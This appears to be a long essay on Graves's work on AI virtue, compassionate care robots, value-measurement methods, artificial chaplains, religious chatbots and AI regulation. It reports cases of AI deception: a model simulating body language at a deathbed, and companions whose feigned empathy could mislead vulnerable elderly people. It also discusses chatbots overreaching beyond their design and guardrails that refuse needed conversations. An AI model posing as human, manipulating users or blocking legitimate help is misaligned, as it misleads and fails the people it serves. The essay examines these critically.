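People face a similar circle. Aristotle thought they become just by doing just acts, and in practice parents and teachers start them off. Human carers could do this for the companion, correcting it case by case, for as long as they are better judges than it is. This would be less reliable if AI systems built further AI systems over many generations, a concern raised in the editorial, because the teacher would then be a machine whose own judgment somebody had to align. Human education also offers no proven method to copy. *Phronesis (Practical Wisdom) as a Type of Contextual Integrative Thinking*, by Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues, notes how little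 psychologists know about how people develop practical wisdom.

Groff and Symons (2023) raise a more basic doubt about whether full moral virtue, as Aristotle understood it, can be straightforwardly treated as an algorithm. Their argument is good against writing practical wisdom down as a rulebook. It is less decisive against systems that learn from cases, because nobody writes out their responses in advance, though learning from cases doesn't guarantee virtue either. In *Gracing of Sociotechnical Virtues* (2025), Graves extends virtue to cover computational dispositions and norms. He says that whether AI can be virtuous depends on how one defines "AI" and "virtue", but Groff and Symons could reject his definition.

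The 2025 article calls artificial practical wisdom both harder and simpler than artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most intellectual work. It is plausibly harder because a general system can practise on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, but no computer can check an answer to the woman's question. It is simpler because a wise system needn't be good at everything. The companion, for example, has to know one care home well. But this advantage lasts only while the job stays narrow, and the larger concerns in the editorial are about systems whose jobs won't stay narrow.

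In February 2026, Graves gave a talk on whether the key to safe AI is making it wiser instead of smarter, according to AI and Faith's announcement, *Teaching AI to Care*. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) also think that AI has become smart faster than it has become wise, and they describe the gap more concretely. They treat wisdom as a way of managing problems that analysis can't solve, such as a choice between values that can't be measured on one scale. People handle these problems with rules of thumb, stories, and metacognition, which is the monitoring and control of their own thinking. They use metacognition to look for missing information, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the result makes sense. In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's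 history.

In the care home, the rules of thumb "tell the truth" and "keep her calm" conflict. A companion with good metacognition would recognise that it doesn't know which answer will hurt her less, look up what happened on earlier nights, and perhaps defer to the carer. Researchers could test much of this, for example by checking whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy. That makes the proposal easier to start on than Graves's.

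But it doesn't provide a reason to care about her. A competent fraudster also knows the limits of his knowledge, imagines his victim's point of view and watches for signs that the plan is failing. Some of the psychological theories that Johnson and colleagues review include moral aims such as the common good, but their own plan for machines relies mainly on metacognition.

Aristotle's virtues don't guarantee concern for her either. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a "Constitution for the Virtuous Agent" drawn from the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Its final article makes the AI's own rational flourishing the goal, and its preamble commends helping people insofar as this helps the AI exercise its virtues. A companion that followed this constitution might sit with the woman for the sake of reasoning well. This is probably the best argument for pairing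 practical wisdom with compassion, as Graves does, because compassion starts from her distress.

### Evidence from people, and from machines

Graves and Compson cite a good deal of research, largely on human carers, that links compassionate care to better clinical outcomes, more satisfied patients and less burnout among staff. Patients' own reports in a review by Shane Sinclair and colleagues were more modest. Some felt that compassion had directly benefited their health, but more said it had mainly improved their well-being and their relationship with the staff.

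Baguley and colleagues analysed what patients took as signs that a physician cared. Listening and paying attention came up most, then following up and running tests. Genuine understanding came fifth, and body language and empathy sixth. A machine could do a fair amount of what is at the top of that list. But these patients were describing physicians, and they may value a busy doctor's listening partly because the doctor is giving them time that other people want.

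There is much less evidence about AI. Graves and Compson write that compassionate AI can improve trust, recovery and health outcomes, but one of the works they cite for this, by Birkhäuer and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of trust in health care professionals. They also acknowledge that the field lacks definitions precise enough for engineers and a platform for developing and evaluating such systems. AI and Faith describes the podcast version of the 2026 talk as covering healthcare applications that are "already demonstrating what compassionate AI looks like in practice", but such demonstrations don't establish that patients do better. The research on human carers is a good reason to run trials of compassionate AI, but it isn't enough to predict their results.

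### Objections to machine care

Some critics would object even if the trials went well. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argue that an AI that can only recognise emotions would make manipulation easier, and that one that simulates shared feeling would be deceptive and undermine the meaning of real empathy. Sherry Turkle and colleagues, who studied sociable robots with children and old people, argue that inauthentic relationships cause social harm, especially to the vulnerable.

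Graves and Compson reply partly by citing other studies. Amanda and Noel Sharkey argue that the benefits of robot companions don't necessarily depend on deception, and Anne Aronsson found that some elderly patients in Japan prefer robot care because they don't feel obliged to give anything back. These patients prefer the robot because it is a robot, so they haven't been deceived. Graves and Compson also question what "genuine" care means. Buddhist thought describes the self as five interacting processes: bodily form, feeling, perception, volition and consciousness. On that view, humans have no essence that a machine would lack, and nothing rules out a machine developing any one of the five processes.

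This is a reply to people who say that a machine could never care. But the objection about deception concerns machines that don't care now, and Graves and Compson concede that AI so far lacks the sense of being an experiencing subject. They accept that developers must allow for people's dependence on authentic emotion and tendency to see machines as human. That is difficult with the woman in the care home, because even if the companion tells her that it is a machine, she may have forgotten by the next night.

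Robert Sparrow argues that purely robotic eldercare would be dystopian even if old people chose it and felt happier with it, because a good life includes real social relations and respect from others. Graves and Compson agree, but answer that some robotic care is inevitable and should therefore be compassionate. This is reasonable up to a point, but Graves himself told ReligionWise, when discussing the speed of AI development, that inevitability is not a good ethical position. The answer also overlooks how compassionate robots could affect the decisions of those who pay for care. A care home could more easily justify cutting its night staff if each room had a compassionate robot.

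Vallor's warning about handing care over to robots concerns carers' skills as well as their morality. In 2024 Graves and Compson answered that AI should augment human care, not replace it. Graves has since moved closer to Vallor. In *Formed Through Limitation*, a 2026 AI and Faith essay on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, he argues that AI systems that perform care can erode the practice through which people learn to care. He attributes this to optimisation rather than misuse, because optimisation removes the effort, waiting and error that partly teach people to care. AI is also changing the communities that might protect such experiences, so they may no longer recognise what needs protecting.

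"Augment, don't replace" is therefore a weaker answer than it was in 2024, because a tool that only assists can still remove the difficult part. Graves ends the essay by asking how anyone can tell a limit that forms people from an inefficiency they could safely remove. The woman's fifteenth question could be a formative limit for a young carer on the night shift, or it could be an inefficiency.

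## Language models in theology and spiritual care

The AI companion in the care home would have to infer what matters to a woman from her words. Graves spent years on a simpler version of that task, using software to measure the values people express in speech and writing. More recently, he has turned to conversational software.

### Measuring values in interviews

At Fuller and Caltech, Graves, Reimer and colleagues studied caregivers in L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. *Economic Behavioral and Semantic Analysis of Generosity and Fairness in L'Arche Caregivers* (2015) paired the caregivers' economic behaviour with an analysis of their language. In a related project, *Investigating Implicit Aspects of Virtue*, Van Slyke and Graves set out to look for humility in interviews with hospice workers and Holocaust rescuers.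 They mainly used latent semantic analysis, which Graves also used at Notre Dame to compare scientists with musicians.

The method assumes that words with similar meanings keep similar company. In Graves's example, "cat" and "dog" both turn up near "feeding" and "petting". The software starts from an 11-million-word collection of school and first-year college reading, and compresses its patterns of word use into a space of 300 dimensions. Any new text then becomes a vector, a list of 300 numbers that gives a direction in that space. The similarity of two texts *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

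cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes it possible to compare a single paragraph with a long interview.

Graves used interviews of about an hour each, in which 27 laboratory scientists and 44 ensemble musicians in the United States and Britain discussed what makes someone good in their field. He scored every transcript against twelve short texts, each describing one value. The honesty text, for example, begins "You should tell the truth." Scores on three of the values distinguished the groups.

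| Value | Scientists' average similarity | Musicians' average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.215 | 0.146 |
| Integrity | 0.301 | 0.269 |
| Religious | 0.201 | 0.273 |

Graves suggests that honesty is almost a requirement for being a scientist. Someone who lacks scepticism may still be a reasonably good scientist, but colleagues may stop regarding someone dishonest as a scientist.

A more mundane explanation for the honesty result is vocabulary. The honesty text includes instructions to "stick to the evidence" and provide accurate information, which is how scientists talk anyway. Graves considers a version of this objection and replies that if the values were just more relevant to science, scepticism should have separated the groups too. That is a decent reply, because the scepticism text mentions data and results and still showed no significant difference. The religious result is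 weaker, because the religious text mentions church and worship and the musicians, as Graves points out, performed religious music.

The method also ignores word order and drops very common words, so a musician who called honesty overrated could score much like one who prized it. A modern language model would usually detect the difference, but how it represents honesty is much harder to examine. With the older method, anyone can read the twelve texts and argue about them, and Graves values it partly because it makes the researcher's bias visible.

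### A topic model of Aquinas

Graves then applied text analysis to theology itself. In *Computational Topic Models for Theological Investigations* (2022), he built a topic model from an English translation of the part of Aquinas's *Summa Theologica* that deals with morality. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same passages and represents each passage as a mixture of those groups. Graves used the model to interpret both Aquinas and recent papal encyclicals, so a reader could look for Aquinas's themes in the encyclicals.

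The theologian Sallie McFague describes theological models as holding concepts and metaphors in tension. Someone who calls God a mother, for instance, means it seriously but not literally. Graves drew on her account to ask whether a computational model could keep that tension, and concluded that it could.

This seems right if the model includes the person reading it. The software supplies groups of words, and a theologian who knows Aquinas can see a metaphor in them. That doesn't mean the software grasps the metaphor. Graves's phrase "computer-augmented interpretations" fits the more modest reading.

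### ChatGPT as a research assistant

*ChatGPT's Significance for Theology* is a four-page editorial from 2023. Graves considers what generative AI could mean for theological education, theologies of culture, systematic theology and scholarship, according to his summary for AI and Faith. The summary also raises a doctrinal question about human creativity. The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner calls humans "created co-creators", meaning they are part of creation and their ability to create reflects the image of God. Now that software can write and paint, theologians have a reason to ask what this creativity consists of.

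In the editorial's most concrete claim, Graves expected that graduate students could question a language model fine-tuned on an area of theology, compare many scholars' positions, and improve their writing through immediate feedback, though they would still have to formulate their own arguments. He compared the gain in efficiency to the physical sciences' move from slide rules to calculators and then supercomputers. Ted Peters, a pastor and professor, quoted the claim in Patheos' *Is ChatGPT intelligent?* and joked that his students would no longer need him.

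The comparison with calculators hasn't aged well. Graves has since told ReligionWise that people tend to believe machines partly because calculators are usually better at maths than they are, and that generative AI lacks this reliability. A student who asks a model how five theologians differ on grace may get four right answers and one fluent mistake, which she won't spot unless she has read that theologian. Current models can also draft the argument as well as the survey of positions, so a student who formulates her own argument is now following a rule, whereas in 2023 she was partly making up for the tool's limits.

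### A patient's question

Graves turned to patient care in *Modeling Morality and Spirituality in Artificial Chaplains*, which the University of San Francisco lists among his 2024 publications. An artificial chaplain is an AI system that takes part in spiritual care. The levels of interpretation from his earlier work suggest how such a system might approach a patient.

In *My artificial chaplains*, published in The Christian Century, Danielle Hansen describes recovering from a bad fall on a hiking trail and asking a chatbot, "Was my fall the result of sin?" Hansen is an Episcopal priest who oversees the chaplaincy programme at Emory University's Candler School of Theology. Her question is a good test question, and the following illustration applies Graves's levels to it. The illustration doesn't come from his chaplain paper.

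Physically, Hansen lost her footing, which has nothing to do with sin. Biologically, she had open wounds, a sprained hip and a mild concussion. A concussion can cloud thinking, so an artificial chaplain should consider whether the person asking needs medical care first. Psychologically, the question could express guilt, or a wish for the accident to have had a reason. Socially, its meaning depends on who is asking. Hansen is a theologian who already knew how she would answer, but the same words from someone whose church treats accidents as punishment might be a plea for reassurance. The moral-spiritual level is the only one at which the question concerns what sin is and whether God punishes people this way.

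Depending on the interpretation, the AI might call for help, offer comfort, ask about the patient's church or discuss the Book of Job. The best first reply is probably to ask what made her wonder. Self-reckoning also has the AI examine its own part in the exchange. It should take into account that it isn't ordained or in the room, and that a frightened patient may give its answer more authority than it deserves.

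The levels are useful here because they keep the AI from treating every religious question as a request for doctrine, but they don't determine which interpretation fits this patient. A human chaplain often learns that by sitting with someone and saying very little.

Royce's idea of interpreting one person to another suggests a more modest job for language models, explaining a patient's beliefs to medical staff as hospital chaplains already do. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) asks whether AI tools could help patients clarify their spiritual needs to doctors, or advise care providers about a patient's tradition. A language model seems better suited to this than to deathbed care, because the patient and the doctor can both correct it.

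### What chatbots do at a deathbed

In December 2025, researchers gave four AI models a scenario in Dutch in which someone keeping vigil beside a dying father doesn't know what to do or how to be. *Relating to AI in Spiritual Care* reports that the models, once told to act as spiritual care providers, did relatively well at giving information, treating the person's emotions as normal and offering reassurance. The researchers' main criticism was that the models treated even existential matters as problems to solve rather than experiences to live through and share with others. The researchers blame the models' programming and say the models "cannot help" it. One small experiment can't establish that, since different instructions or training might produce a more patient reply.

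In one response, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, "I move a little closer and take my time before I reply." The researchers count this simulated body language among the things the models did relatively well, but it deserved more suspicion. The model has no body, and Graves's red line against posing as human applies here. The instruction to play a care provider partly justifies the response, but the person at the bedside might still want to know that no one else is there.

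Better evidence is scarce. Winiger, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care*, recruited 149 experts to rate 213 items about uses, risks and professional skills. They describe this as the first empirical investigation of its kind, but it collects informed opinion, which can't show how patients fare. Wester, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*, relate chaplains' views to "attunement", a way of understanding the delicate experiences that care technologies provide. One project might have gone further by studying whether spiritual care eases moral injury in trauma nurses. A chaplain who was asked to help with it describes it in *There's an App for That*, from the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America. The project leaders thought AI chaplain avatars would be enough to deliver the care, but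 the project was suspended indefinitely after chaplains raised concerns.

### First questions and long conversations

Graves said he sees some benefit in religious chatbots in an episode of the Institute for Religious and Cultural Understanding's *ReligionWise* released on 15 January 2026. He thinks people may be more comfortable asking a machine a simple question than asking a representative of organised religion, and that having asked it once, they may find it easier to approach a pastor or priest. He also thinks people turn to chatbots because churches aren't meeting a need, and that churches could learn from the questions people ask chatbots.

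His list of dangers is longer. Some apps present themselves as biblical characters, which Graves puts under the same prohibition as posing as human. Users also can't tell whether an app's makers built it over a long weekend with a free language model or refined it carefully with many people. He doubts that developers could solve this by training a model only on religious texts, because there are too few such texts to make it good at language. They could do more by directing the later stage of training, which companies now use mostly for safety, towards mental or spiritual health. Even then they would have to choose whose religion to include and decide, for example, whether an app for evangelical Christians should draw on papal encyclicals.

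The danger Graves explains best is that a superficial conversation that goes well leads the user to trust the chatbot with deeper subjects, gradually moving the conversation further from anything the model was designed for. Language models are also bad at saying they don't know and referring the user to someone who does. Graves worries especially about people with mental health problems who can't separate the conversation from reality, and said "it's almost unexpected if it goes well."

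Graves thinks guardrails, the obvious remedy, can block the conversation a person needs. Suppose a widower types that he wants to be with his wife again. He may be expressing a hope of heaven or thinking of killing himself, and a chaplain would ask which he meant. A chatbot that steers away from any talk of death protects him if he is suicidal, but leaves him without help if he wants to talk about heaven. Loosening the guardrail would allow that conversation but put him at risk if he is suicidal. A wrong guess about suicide is far worse than an unhelpful reply about heaven, so I expect cautious companies to accept many unhelpful replies.

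Graves said that, for now, individuals have to judge for themselves whether such a conversation could help them without doing harm. He called that a tough situation, and it is toughest for the people he worries about most, because someone losing touch with reality will struggle to make that judgment.

He is also wary of reports that a chatbot has said something profound. If people make millions of pieces of toast every day, one will probably look like Jesus, and millions of conversations will likewise produce a few wise ones by chance. Even a very rare harmful failure will also happen to somebody if enough people use the product.

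### Human worth without uniqueness

Chatbots also unsettle believers who never use them for prayer. Graves places this unease at the end of a long series of discoveries. Biologists found that human cells resemble those of animals and plants, and astronomers found that the Earth is a tiny part of the cosmos. Many people responded by locating human worth in reason or creativity, which no other animal seemed to share to the same degree. Engineers then built machines that can do some of what people had meant by reason and creativity.

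Graves proposes that people stop looking for a special capacity that gives humans their worth. If people have worth because God loves them, a clever machine does not reduce that worth. He admits that this is a hard change for anyone whose faith rests on human exceptionalism.

The argument works for believers who accept its premise. Secular readers need another basis for dignity, and Graves offers them less help, although his work on compassion suggests the capacity to suffer as one. His answer also leaves the status of machines open. He asks who we are to say that God can't use an AI if it could one day grow through spiritual conversation. But God could use a thing that has no worth of its own, such as the burning bush mentioned in the interview.

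### Half an hour for ethics

Much of Graves's work at AI and Faith is introducing people to each other. When he found the network, it had 100 to 150 members, while he was used to gathering 10 or 15 people for a project. He started as a volunteer and took on more responsibility, including running grants. The network connects religious leaders who need technical advice with scholars and religious technologists. Graves sees part of his job as mentoring those technologists, since it took him about 20 years to connect the two halves of his own life. He told AI and Faith that he has also acted as a liaison with Partnership on AI.

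In Graves's experience, developers are often willing to hear about ethics. But tech companies tend to treat it as compliance, a matter for the legal department, and engineers don't want lawyers in their technical work. Graves would rather present ethics as part of being a good engineer, in a form that fits the half hour a developer can spare.

One candidate is the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which looks at what people are actually free to do and be. Graves and his co-authors apply it to internal audits of AI development in a 2025 paper listed on PhilPeople. For a religious chatbot, a developer could ask whether the app leaves its users more able to take part in a religious community. A company could then test Graves's hope about first questions by finding out how many users go on to speak to a pastor, priest or imam and how many speak only to the app.

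### Regulating the process

A developer with half an hour can change a dataset or a warning message but usually can't change a release date. Graves told ReligionWise that company leaders resist anything that slows them down because they see falling behind in the AI race as a threat to the company's existence. RAND urges companies to resist the pressure for rapid releases. This is good advice, but competition gives companies a reason not to follow it.

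Graves's case for regulation is partly commercial. Health care usually adopts technology late, but he thinks it moved quickly on AI because the US Food and Drug Administration treated AI as a medical device. Companies already knew that approval process and could plan for it. Companies developing self-driving cars, by contrast, faced state governments that were still deciding how to regulate them. The comparison is suggestive, though driving on a public road may also be a harder problem than helping a doctor read a scan.

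Graves would model the rules for language models on those for drug manufacturing, where regulators check the process as well as the product. A factory must keep its environment clean, know where its ingredients come from and make each batch the same way. Language models change every few months, so he would regulate how companies build them. Regulators could ask where the data came from and whether the company had permission to use it, how the company chose the people who try to make the model misbehave, and what result would stop a release.

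This is a sensible place to start, but the analogy with drug manufacturing is incomplete. A clean factory guarantees that the next batch matches the one that passed its trials, which is valuable only because somebody first tested the drug on patients. No equivalent trial exists for spiritual chatbots. Rules for large developers would also miss someone who builds a Jesus app on a free model, unless they covered whoever releases the app to the public.
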